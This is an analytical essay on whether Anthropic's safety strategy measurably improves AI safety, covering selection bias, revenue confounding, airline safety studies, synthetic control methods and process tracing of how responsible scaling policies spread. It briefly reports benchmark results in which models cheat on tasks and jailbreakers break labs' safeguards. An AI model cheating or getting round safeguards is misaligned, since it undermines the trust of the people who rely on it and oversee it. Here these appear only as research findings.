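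Open weights make the comparison harder still. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish model weights for anyone to download, and all four got a D− or failed in the July index. Carelessness may explain some of these grades, but open weights also rule out certain safeguards. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers. A lab can't disable a model that is already on thousands of other people's computers, or stop those people from removing its filters. But a lab may keep its weights closed for commercial rather than safety reasons, because it is hard to charge much for a model that anyone can download.

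### Who joins a safety-focused lab

Suppose two labs each employ 50 careful researchers. One announces that safety is now its mission, and 30 careful researchers move there from the other, leaving the labs with 80 and 20. So far, the mission has only changed where the same 100 careful researchers work. But the labs' safety scores drift apart, and comparing them makes the mission seem to have done a lot of good.

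Something like this happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and hired mostly from the AI safety community. The move may still have been worthwhile, if people who worry about safety achieve more together than they would spread among colleagues who don't. We can't tell from the gap between the two labs' scores, because the departures may have lowered OpenAI's score as well as raised Anthropic's.

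Safety researchers haven't left only one of the companies. Some publicly quit each of them in a single week of February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). But a few resignations don't show the overall pattern. To see it, we would need to know how many safety researchers each lab gained and lost over several years, and whether the people who left had been the more cautious ones.

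Investors also choose which labs to back. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Investors who object can invest elsewhere, so those who stay are probably more willing than most to pay for safety. Anthropic's structure also limits their power to oppose spending on safety. A company controlled by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the shares held mainly by strategic business partners carry almost no votes.

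Another kind of selection makes safety look cheaper than it is. Building frontier models is very expensive, and a lab that gave up too much revenue for safety would probably fall behind or close, and so drop out of the rankings. If we compare only labs still at the frontier, we may conclude that safety is affordable just because the labs that couldn't afford it are missing from the comparison.

### Revenue as both cause and result

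Revenue is especially hard to handle because it can come before a lab's strategy has any effect, or result from it. At least three causal paths may be at work:

strategy → safety

strategy → reputation → revenue → safety

early backing → strategy, and early backing → revenue → safety

On the top path, people who worry about catastrophe build safeguards that others wouldn't. On the middle path, a reputation for safety attracts customers, whose payments fund more safety work, so revenue is a mediator (a step through which the cause has its effect). On the bottom path, market position is a confounder, because founders with a strong research record and rich supporters can afford both to promise caution and to build a successful business that pays for it.

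Suppose the strategy adds 4 points to a lab's safety score directly and also brings in $10 billion of revenue. Early backing brings in another $20 billion, and every $5 billion of revenue pays for safety work worth one point. A lab with both the strategy and the backing will outscore a lab with neither by 10 points: 4 directly from the strategy, 2 from the revenue the strategy brought in, and 4 from the revenue the backing brought in.

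The true effect of the strategy is 6 points. If we ignore revenue, we credit the strategy with all 10. If we adjust for revenue, by asking how the labs would compare if they earned the same amount, we get 4, because we also remove the 2 points that the strategy added by attracting customers. With real labs, we wouldn't know the numbers needed to correct either estimate.

The usual remedy is to adjust only for conditions that existed before the strategy began. For example, a hospital's budget in the year before it introduces a safety programme can't be a result of the programme. But Anthropic has had its safety strategy from the start, so it has no earlier revenue to adjust for. Researchers could adjust for its first round of funding instead, but the mission probably attracted some of that money too.

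Adjusting for revenue can also introduce an error. If a focus on safety reduces a lab's sales, a safety-focused lab that earns as much as an ordinary one must have some other advantage, such as better managers. Better managers may also make a lab safer. In a comparison of labs with equal revenue, their effect on safety would then look like an effect of the strategy.

### Money and safety in other industries

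All this would matter little if a company's finances had no effect on safety. The best evidence that they do comes from airlines, which have enough accidents for statistical analysis. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose modelled each airline's expected number of accidents as its number of flights multiplied by an accident rate that could depend on the previous year's operating profit margin. Using the previous year's margin meant that the cost of an accident could not affect the margin used to explain it. Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the dangers of flying in Alaska, and changes over time that affected all airlines.

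A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with an accident rate about 7.4% lower. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate was 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the ratio of about two usually required for statistical significance.

Some airlines may have better managers, who both make more money and prevent more accidents. To check, Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in management. The link between profits and accidents became stronger and more precisely estimated. That makes it more likely that money itself affects safety, although a new management team could still change both at once.

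The link seemed strongest at small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest, perhaps because large airlines can borrow more easily or because regulators watch them more closely. It's hard to say whether AI labs are more like small airlines or large ones. The leading labs can raise vast sums, as large airlines can, but no regulator inspects them the way the Federal Aviation Administration inspects airlines.

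Higher profits don't always go with fewer accidents, either. A later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a Brigham Young University news release. For each 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Managers close to a target may be more tempted to cut safety spending to reach it. If so, we would need to know how close a lab is to the results its investors expect, as well as how rich it is.

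Rose's study also shows that such questions need a lot of data. The airlines averaged 1.35 accidents a year each. Earlier studies with fewer airlines and years had found little connection between accidents and profits. When Rose split the data into separate ten-year periods, the standard errors doubled and the results became inconclusive.

Rose studied whether having more money makes companies safer, but a safety-focused lab also hopes that its safety work will bring in money. Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, looked for effects in both directions at 469 companies from the S&P 500 index of large US firms. They used 1990 ratings of how the companies treated employees, communities and the environment, among other things. Three experts set the weight of each part of the rating. Waddock and Graves then tested whether profits in 1989 predicted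 the ratings, and whether the ratings predicted profits in 1991, allowing for each company's size, debt and industry.

Both predictions held on most measures. Companies with higher profits had better ratings a year later, which fits the theory that firms behave better when they have spare resources. Companies with better ratings also had higher profits a year later, except when Waddock and Graves measured profit as a return on shareholders' equity. They suggested a "virtuous circle", in which profits fund good conduct, which then raises profits. They also said some companies might only be posturing, doing just enough to avoid bad publicity.

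The dates are weaker evidence for the circle than they seem. A company that was profitable in 1989 was probably profitable in 1991 too. So even if profits improved ratings and ratings did nothing for profits, companies with good ratings in 1990 would still tend to have high profits in 1991. The study didn't control for earlier profits. Zhao and Murrell repeated the analysis with more companies over a longer period in *Revisiting the corporate social performance‐financial performance link* (2016). They concluded that the original findings may not generalise, and they particularly doubted that good conduct improves profits. There is better evidence that spare money improves conduct. *Slack‐resources hypothesis*, a study of 624 listed US companies from 2001 to 2007, found that earlier financial success led to better social performance.

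Social ratings are very different from AI safeguards, and airline accidents are only somewhat more comparable. Still, the evidence that money improves conduct is stronger than the evidence that good conduct makes money, so we have more reason to suspect that Anthropic's finances explain part of its good scores than to assume that its safety work paid for itself.

### Has safety helped Anthropic's business?

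Many critics think that safety has helped Anthropic's sales. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". When Anthropic warns that a model is dangerously capable, it also tells customers that the model is very capable, and Thompson has some sympathy for those who call such warnings marketing. But he argues that Anthropic sincerely believes in its commitment to safety, and that this belief lets it pursue its business interests aggressively with a clear conscience.

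The case that safety has been costly rests mainly on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

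Such warnings don't show what Anthropic has actually lost, because companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In April, two months after Trump's announcement, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Axios cites in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). This doesn't show that the refusal helped the business either, since Anthropic might have grown faster without it, and many customers may have come for better models without considering the refusal.

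Comparing purchases by different kinds of customers might settle the argument, though total revenue can't. After February, companies that do a lot of work for the federal government had reason to drop Claude whatever they thought of Anthropic's principles, while similar companies with no federal work didn't, and might have admired the refusal. If the refusal lost Anthropic business, federal contractors' spending on Claude should have fallen relative to that of similar companies. If it helped Anthropic's reputation, companies without federal work should have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic soon after the news, before either lab released a better model. Both could have happened, and then we would have to add up the gains and losses.

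This would be evidence about only one refusal, and other safety measures may affect sales differently. Business customers may pay for an agent that doesn't cheat, but few will know how well a lab guards its model weights. Spending on protections that customers can't see would be better evidence that a lab puts safety ahead of revenue, although a lab also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from stealing its models.

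### What a comparison can refute

Even a comparison of very few labs can disprove a sweeping claim. If an executive says no commercial lab can use a certain safeguard and stay in business, a single lab that does both proves the executive wrong, whether it uses the safeguard out of principle, to please customers or because officials insisted.

When FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, it also published a minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. Google and xAI have wealthy parent companies, so they could hardly claim that these defences are unaffordable, though a much smaller developer might have a better case. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, so its use of a safeguard shows only that a rich lab can afford it.

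The same test applies to claims in favour of safety-focused labs. Google's models resisted prompt injection better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's in Gray Swan's tests, which is a counterexample to the claim that only a lab with a safety mission will build strong defences.

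## Can a synthetic control stand in for the missing comparison lab?

Economists often have to judge the effect of an event that happened in only one place. In 1980 Fidel Castro let Cubans leave through the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 came to the United States, most of them to Miami. To estimate the effect on wages and jobs there, the economist David Card compared Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg. Cunningham's textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* recounts that Card explained his choice of cities in a footnote, and that different cities might have given a different answer. People who compare AI labs also choose their comparisons. Anthropic looks very safe next to xAI, but next to OpenAI it looks slightly better or slightly worse, depending on the test.

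A synthetic control reduces this freedom by replacing the single rival with a weighted average of several. The researcher calculates the weights so that the average resembles the treated unit (the one that adopted the policy) as it was before the policy began. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

### A California without its tobacco law

In November 1988 California passed Proposition 99, which raised the tax on a pack of cigarettes by 25 cents and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales then fell, but they had already been falling in California and in the rest of the country. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimates how much of the later fall was due to the law.

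They first chose the donor pool, the set of units that can go into the average. Donors have to show what happens without the policy, so the researchers removed four states that had introduced large tobacco programmes, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia, which left 38 states.

Each donor state then received a weight. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to one, so the weighted average had to stay within the donors' range. A computer searched for the weights that best matched California before the law on cigarette sales in three earlier years, cigarette prices, incomes, beer consumption and share of young people. Thirty-three states got a weight of zero. The resulting "synthetic California" was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut.

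In 1988 Californians bought 90.1 packs of cigarettes per person, compared with 91.6 in synthetic California and a plain average of 114.2 across the 38 states. The real and synthetic Californias stayed close from 1970 to 1988. This 19-year match is the main reason to trust the method, because a mixture of states that moved with California for that long was probably responding to the same influences, including some that nobody had measured.

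Call the treated unit 0 and number the donors from 1 to *J*. If *Y* is the outcome and *w*ⱼ is the weight on donor *j*, the estimated effect in year *t* is

*Y*₀ₜ − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ, where every *w*ⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *w*ⱼ = 1.

The symbol Σⱼ means "add up over all the donors". The sum estimates what California's sales would have been without the law. After 1988, actual sales dropped well below that estimate. By 2000, annual sales per person were about 26 packs lower in California than in synthetic California, and from 1989 to 2000 the law cut sales by roughly a quarter.

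The weights depend only on data from before the policy, so a researcher can publish them before anyone knows the result, as Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls*, a guide to when the method works. In the argument over Anthropic, this would keep either side from picking comparison labs to suit its conclusion.

### Placebo tests with five labs

A gap can also open by chance. To see how often, Abadie and colleagues pretended that each of the 38 donor states had passed the law instead, built a synthetic version of it, and measured the gap between the two. Some states had matched their synthetic versions badly even before 1988, so the researchers divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If the law had done nothing, and each state had been equally likely to be the one that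 passed it, the chance of California ranking first would have been 1/39, or 0.026, which is the test's *p*-value.

With *J* donors, the lab being studied can at best rank first out of *J* + 1, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*J* + 1). With five donor labs, that minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires 19 donors, and there aren't 19 other frontier labs. Using all eight other companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would make the lowest possible value about 0.11.

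A larger effect wouldn't lower this limit. A strategy that made a lab a hundred times safer would get the same *p*-value, 0.17, as one that barely put it in first place. Testing more models or testing them for longer wouldn't lower the limit either, because the smallest possible *p*-value depends on the number of labs.

A single unusual donor also matters much more in a small group. Cunningham uses the method to study Texas, which more than doubled its prison capacity in the three years from 1993. Texas had the second-highest ratio of 46 states, so even with one state above it, its *p*-value was 2/46, or 0.04, which passes the usual threshold. A lab that ranked second of six would have a *p*-value of 2/6, or 0.33.

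*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) offers a partial remedy. Its test leaves out two units at a time instead of one, which produces many more comparisons and a finer scale of *p*-values. In simulations with 30 states and a 2% threshold, it could detect large effects, which the ordinary test can never do with so few states. It also raised false alarms less often than the threshold allowed. But the proven guarantee is weaker than the simulation results. For six labs and a 5% threshold, it allows a false alarm up to one time in six.

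These calculations also assume that each unit was equally likely to adopt the policy. Lei and Sudijono found that the California result holds as long as no state's chance of adopting it differed from an equal share by more than a factor of about 1.4. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they worried about safety, so their company was surely much more likely than an average lab to adopt a safety-focused strategy.

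### What the AI labs lack

Anthropic has presented itself as safety-focused since it was founded, so there is no earlier period to match a synthetic control to. The method therefore can't estimate the effect of the founding strategy. At best it could estimate the effect of a later change, such as the first RSP in September 2023. OpenAI did change course when it set up its capped-profit company in 2019, but the scorecards that cover AI labs don't go back nearly that far.

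A lab that scores higher than all its rivals also can't be matched by an average of them. In the tobacco study, New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales of any donor state in every year before the law, so no average of other states could reproduce its sales. The average squared error between New Hampshire and its synthetic version before 1988 was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Anthropic has the same problem in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, where it came first. The closest possible average is a "synthetic Anthropic" that is 100% OpenAI, the runner-up.

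Researchers can sometimes get around this by matching changes in the outcome instead of its level. Abadie warns that the level may matter too, because units at different levels can follow different trends. That seems likely here, since a lab near the top of a scale has little room to improve, while a lab near the bottom can gain a lot just by publishing its first safety framework.

The records are also much too short. California had 19 years of annual data from before its law. Gray Swan's public tests are too new to have a history, and the Future of Life Institute has changed its indicators, so its grades are hard to compare over time.

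A short record can also produce a perfect match that is meaningless. Five weights that must add up to one leave four free choices, which can be enough to reproduce four past readings exactly, even if the labs have nothing in common. Abadie notes that adding donors makes this worse when there are few readings. This is a problem for studying labs, because a placebo test needs more donors.

A study of crime in Philadelphia shows how this can go wrong. The city's prosecutors pursued fewer cases from 2015 to 2019, and homicides rose. The study compared Philadelphia with an average of Detroit, New Orleans and New York that matched its homicides over the previous five years, and drew strong conclusions about the policy. Gelman, in *Springboards to overconfidence*, objects that homicide rates vary a lot between cities, and that three cities that matched Philadelphia for five years might not match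 it for the next five. Abadie, replying to Gelman, agrees that synthetic controls don't automatically solve the problem of having one treated unit, but adds that nothing else does either.

Synthetic control works best when the outcome changes smoothly, because a small effect can't be detected among large random swings. AI labs' scores can jump from one model to the next. In Gray Swan's tests, the cheating rate fell by ten points between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If a policy had changed the rate by two or three points, nobody could separate that effect from the rest of the drop.

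The donors must also not have adopted a similar policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so a study of the RSP would have to exclude the two labs that resemble Anthropic most. Abadie and colleagues excluded Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon for this reason. Those states had acted after early reports that California's law was working, so California may have influenced them. If it did, the study measured the law's effect on smoking in California but left out the effect it had by inspiring other states. A study of AI labs would likewise leave out the race to the top, in which one lab's policy leads others to adopt similar ones.

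Labs may also react before a policy's official date. A lab that plans to publish a safety policy will probably start building the safeguards first, and a rival that hears about the plan may start drafting its own. Abadie recommends moving the start of the study back to a time before anyone could have reacted. This is easy with 19 years of earlier data, but with three or four readings the move might leave no earlier data to match.

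Even a long and close match doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Ferman and Pinto (2018) show in *Revisiting the Synthetic Control Estimator* that the estimate is generally biased if unobserved reasons for adopting a policy also affect the outcome. Suppose a lab tightens its policy because its researchers can see that the next model will be unusually dangerous. Incidents at the lab may then rise even though the policy prevented some. A synthetic lab made up of companies without such a model would have no similar rise, so the policy would appear to have caused the increase. A lab might also tighten its policy because it has just pulled ahead of its competitors and can do so without falling behind, which would bias the estimate in the policy's favour.

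### When the strategy changes the comparison group

More labs and longer records would solve many of these problems, but not spillover, the effect of one lab's strategy on other labs. A synthetic control uses other labs to estimate what would have happened without the strategy. Anthropic hopes its strategy will change those labs, and its critics fear it already has.

The tobacco study had a mild version of this problem. Abadie and colleagues thought anti-smoking feeling might have spread from California to other states, or tobacco companies might have moved advertising money from those states to California. Either would have reduced smoking in the donor states and made the law look less effective than it was. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. When Philadelphia taxed sweetened drinks, purchases fell in the city but rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people shopped across the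 border, according to *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025). Using those areas as the comparison would exaggerate how much the tax reduced purchases.

Both kinds are plausible among AI labs. Rivals may copy a careful lab's safeguards, as other states copied California. Or customers a careful lab turns away may go to a less careful one, much as Philadelphians went outside the city to buy drinks.

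Suppose that a safety-focused lab scores 8 out of 10 for safety and its rivals average 6. Here are two possible histories without its strategy:

| | Lab | Rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, with the strategy | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Without the strategy, history A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Without the strategy, history B | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Histories A and B produce the same observed scores, with the same 2-point gap between the lab and its rivals, but the strategy's effect differs. In history A, the strategy raised the lab's score by 3 points and each rival's by 2, so with four rivals the industry gained 11 points in total. In history B, it raised the lab's score by 1 point and lowered each rival's by 1, so the industry lost 3 points in total.

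The reason is simple arithmetic:

observed gap = gap without the strategy + effect on the lab − effect on rivals.

For history A this is 1 + 3 − 2, and for history B it is 0 + 1 − (−1). A good match before the strategy began would help us estimate only the first term. Suppose the match was good enough to assure us that the gap would have stayed at zero without the strategy. An observed gap of 2 would then show that the lab gained 2 points more from the strategy than its rivals did, but the lab could have gained 3 while they gained 1, or gained nothing while they lost 2. If a race to the top succeeded completely, the rivals would gain as much as the lab, the gap would be zero, and a researcher would report that the strategy had no effect.

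*Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference* (Wei, 2026) shows why comparing the lab with many different mixtures of rivals can't establish how much the strategy affected the lab. If the effects on the lab and on every rival were all one point larger, every comparison would come out the same, because the weights in each mixture add up to one and the extra points cancel. Different mixtures can help to show which rivals gained more than others, but not how much they all gained.

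Researchers therefore need outside information, such as a limit on how large the spillovers could be. Wei tried this with an Arizona law that required employers to check that their workers were allowed to work. An earlier study had estimated that the law reduced the targeted group's share of Arizona's population by 1.5 percentage points, but some of those people may have moved to the states used for comparison. Wei capped the total change in the other states at one, two or four times the size of the group in Arizona. Under all three caps, the data were consistent with the earlier estimate, with no effect, and with an increase.

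AI labs would be even harder to study this way. Only a limited number of migrants can move to other states, but every lab in the world can adopt a safety technique while the lab that invented it goes on using it.

### Allowing for affected rivals

*The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2024) develops a way to keep donors that the policy may have affected. Its example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per person in West Germany. Austria makes up 42% of the usual synthetic West Germany, but reunification may have hurt Austria too, by drawing West German demand and investment towards the East. Leaving Austria out raises the typical error before 1990 from $119 to $271 per person.

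Di Stefano and Mellace keep Austria and also build a synthetic Austria, which is 33% West Germany. Let *θ* be the true effect on West Germany and *γ* the true effect on Austria. If both matches are otherwise accurate and no other donor was affected, then

West Germany's gap = *θ* − 0.42*γ*

Austria's gap = *γ* − 0.33*θ*.

The researchers can measure both gaps, which gives them two equations with two unknowns. Solving these increased the estimated loss to West Germany by at most 1.5%. With the ordinary method, reunification had appeared to make Austrians richer by up to $894 each, but with the inclusive method it appeared to make them poorer by up to $708, although a loss of that size could easily be due to chance.

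The same calculation works for an invented group of three AI developers. Suppose a safety-focused lab's strategy raises its own score by 3 points and a rival's by 2, and doesn't affect a third developer at all. The synthetic lab is half rival and half third developer, and the synthetic rival is half lab and half third developer. The lab's gap is then 3 − 1 = 2, and the rival's is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A researcher who saw only these gaps could solve

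*θ* − 0.5*γ* = 2 and *γ* − 0.5*θ* = 0.5

and recover the true effects, 3 and 2.

Without the third developer, the lab's only match is the rival and the rival's only match is the lab, so the equations become *θ* − *γ* = 1 and *γ* − *θ* = −1. These are the same equation. Effects of 3 and 2 satisfy it, but so do 1 and 0, or −4 and −5. The method therefore needs at least one unaffected unit with a weight above zero to determine the overall level of the effects.

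The researcher also has to know in advance which unit is unaffected, and a mistake can bias the estimates for the others. Suppose the researcher assumes the third developer is unaffected, but the strategy raised its score by 1 point. The gaps would be 1.5 and 0, and the equations would give effects of 2 and 1 for the other two developers. Both estimates would be 1 point too low, which is the full size of the effect the researcher missed.

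It's hard to think of a frontier developer that Anthropic couldn't have affected. Even a company on another continent can read its policies and research. If critics are right that Anthropic has sped up the race, that effect may have reached every developer in it. Safe Superintelligence might have paid less attention to Anthropic's products than others did, but it has no product of its own to score. Abadie notes that the units most like the treated one are often also the most exposed to spillover, so a developer isolated enough to be unaffected would probably be a poor match for Anthropic.

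### A question that might suit the method

A synthetic control works best for a change with a clear date, an outcome measured often for a long time beforehand, and about 20 similar units that the change hardly affected. A change to one lab's policy at least has a date. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. To try to find out whether this weakened the safeguards on its models, testers could make the same set of jailbreak attempts on every lab's models each week.

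Results from before February would be hard to get, because FAR.AI only launched its leaderboard of such tests in July. Testers could attack older models now, provided that the labs still offer them. But weekly tests wouldn't give 52 useful readings a year, because a lab's result will hardly change until it releases a new model or adjusts its filters.

The donor pool would be a bigger problem. By July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so they can't show what happens when a lab keeps them. That leaves xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai from the Future of Life Institute's index. With five donors, the *p*-value can't go below 0.17. Four of the five publish their model weights, and FAR.AI's testers cheaply broke the safeguards of the fifth, xAI. No average of these companies is likely to match Anthropic, whose safeguards held. If Anthropic's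 retreat encouraged the three excluded labs to follow, the study would miss that effect too.

The method is more likely to work when the units being compared aren't labs. To find out whether Anthropic lost business after President Trump's announcement in February 2026 because it had refused the Pentagon's terms, a researcher could use federal contractors as the treated unit, other industries as the donors, and monthly spending on Claude as the outcome. If a payments company such as Ramp could provide separate figures for federal contractors and 30 other industries, the smallest possible *p*-value would be 1/31, or about 0.03. All the industries buy the same models, so a new release would be less likely to distort this comparison than a comparison between labs.

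Monthly figures would also allow a placebo test in time, in which the researcher pretends that the change came earlier and checks whether a gap opens at the false date. In Abadie's example, German reunification is moved from 1990 back to 1980, and the figures for real and synthetic West Germany stay close through the 1980s, separating only around the true date. A researcher could similarly pretend that Trump's announcement came in August 2025. If contractors' spending drifted away from the synthetic version that autumn, a gap after February would be weak evidence that the announcement had an effect.

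Spillover would still limit the answer, because customers in other industries may have admired the refusal and bought more. Suppose contractors' spending was 10 points below that of the synthetic contractors. Contractors could have cut their spending by 10% while other industries kept theirs the same, or cut it by 4% while other industries increased theirs by 6%. If other industries spend much more on Claude than contractors do, the refusal lost Anthropic money in the first case and made it money in the second.

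## Did Anthropic's scaling policy lead other labs to adopt similar ones?

Synthetic control fails when one lab's strategy changes what the others do, and Anthropic published its RSP hoping to influence other labs. In February 2026, the company wrote that its RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", pointing out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed "within a few months".

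The order of events fits that claim, but it would also fit if all three labs had been responding to something else. To choose between explanations of a single event, researchers use process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation should have left and then looking for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the suspects are the hypotheses and the clues are the evidence.

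### Four kinds of test

One hypothesis is that OpenAI wrote its safety framework because Anthropic had published one. Collier sorts tests of a hypothesis by whether the hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

A straw-in-the-wind test can make a hypothesis more or less plausible, but it can't confirm it or rule it out. For example, OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's RSP. The short gap makes imitation a little more plausible, but it could be a coincidence, and a gap of two years wouldn't have ruled imitation out.

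Failing a hoop test rules a hypothesis out, but passing doesn't confirm it. One hoop test for the hypothesis that OpenAI imitated the RSP is whether the people who wrote OpenAI's framework had heard of it. If they hadn't, they can't have been imitating it, but even if they had, they might have had other reasons for what they wrote.

Passing a smoking-gun test is enough to confirm a hypothesis, but not necessary. A memo showing that OpenAI's managers approved the framework because Anthropic had one would practically settle the question. Even if no such memo exists, the managers may have had that reason without writing it down.

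A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest. A complete and candid record of OpenAI's discussions about whether to have a framework might provide one. Investigators rarely get evidence this good, so they usually have to combine several weaker tests.

Collier warns against taking the four categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends newer methods that treat them as matters of degree. The degree is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

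new odds = old odds × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false).

If we look for the evidence and don't find it, we use the probabilities of not finding it instead. Some invented numbers show how the tests differ:

| Test | P(evidence if true) | P(evidence if false) | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.02 |
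| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 |

Finding the smoking gun multiplies the odds by 30, but not finding it lowers them by less than a third. Passing the hoop test only doubles the odds, but failing it divides them by 50.

In *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, Mahoney (2012) points out that some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. One of his examples is the claim that women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If they do, they should be relatively likely to read and to live long. Kerala passes this test, which is evidence for the claim because few places that poor would pass. Knowing about the RSP is a much easier test, since practically everyone who worked on AI safety knew about it. Mahoney also points out that in smoking-gun tests, the more common a piece of evidence normally is, the more its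 absence counts against the hypothesis.

### The order of events

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 2023 it was still part of the Alignment Research Center and was called ARC Evals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | ARC Evals tests GPT-4 for OpenAI ahead of its release |
| July 2023 | Leading labs make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
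| September 2023 | The UK asks leading labs for their safety policies ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes a general proposal for RSPs |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI says that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
| 27 October 2023 | The labs' replies to the UK come out, five days before the summit |
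| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework, just before the next summit, in Paris |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
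| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |

Anthropic's "few months" is fair for OpenAI, which took three, and generous for DeepMind, which took eight. Meta took 17.

This sequence has at least four possible explanations. The other labs may have imitated Anthropic, METR may have persuaded them all, governments may have pushed them, or they may have been planning frameworks anyway.

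### Traces of imitation

OpenAI's staff certainly knew about RSPs while they were planning their own policy, so the hypothesis that Anthropic influenced them passes the hoop test. In its statement for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) explained that it had chosen a different name because a model's capabilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. This also shows that OpenAI saw its policy as the same kind of thing as an RSP, since otherwise it wouldn't have needed to explain the name.

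If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's policy, we might also expect the two to share some odd details, which would be stronger evidence of copying than sensible features both labs could have chosen independently. The most distinctive feature of Anthropic's policy was its single scale of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on US standards for handling dangerous biological materials. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) instead rates each model as low, medium, high or critical in four separate areas: cybersecurity, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, persuasion, and the model's autonomy. With safeguards in place, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below.

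The logic of OpenAI's policy is still very close to Anthropic's, because in both a dangerous capability triggers either stronger safeguards or a halt. When OpenAI published the policy, a commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum described it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* as OpenAI's responsible scaling policy under another name. But OpenAI could have got the logic from METR as easily as from Anthropic.

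OpenAI's acknowledgements point to METR rather than Anthropic as its influence. In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" (RSPs), and linked those words to METR's proposal. Anthropic was the only lab that had adopted such a policy at the time. Years later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* again stated that the company's approach draws on the proposal for RSPs "first introduced by METR". This is only weak evidence against imitation. A company would much rather thank a non-profit than its closest competitor, so we would expect the same acknowledgements even if OpenAI had closely followed Anthropic's policy.

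### Traces of a common source

When Anthropic announced its RSP, it also thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for originating a broader framework for such policies, which it said "inspired our approach". This is more believable than Anthropic's later claim to have influenced others, because companies have little reason to give others undeserved credit.

METR wasn't working only with Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which came out a week after Anthropic's policy, begins by saying that the group had been consulting with "several parties". METR proposed that every RSP should cover five things:

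- limits, meaning the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe
- the protections a lab needs before it reaches them
- the evaluations that would give early warning
- the response if a model passes a limit too soon, including a pause
- accountability, so that outsiders can check that the lab does what it promised

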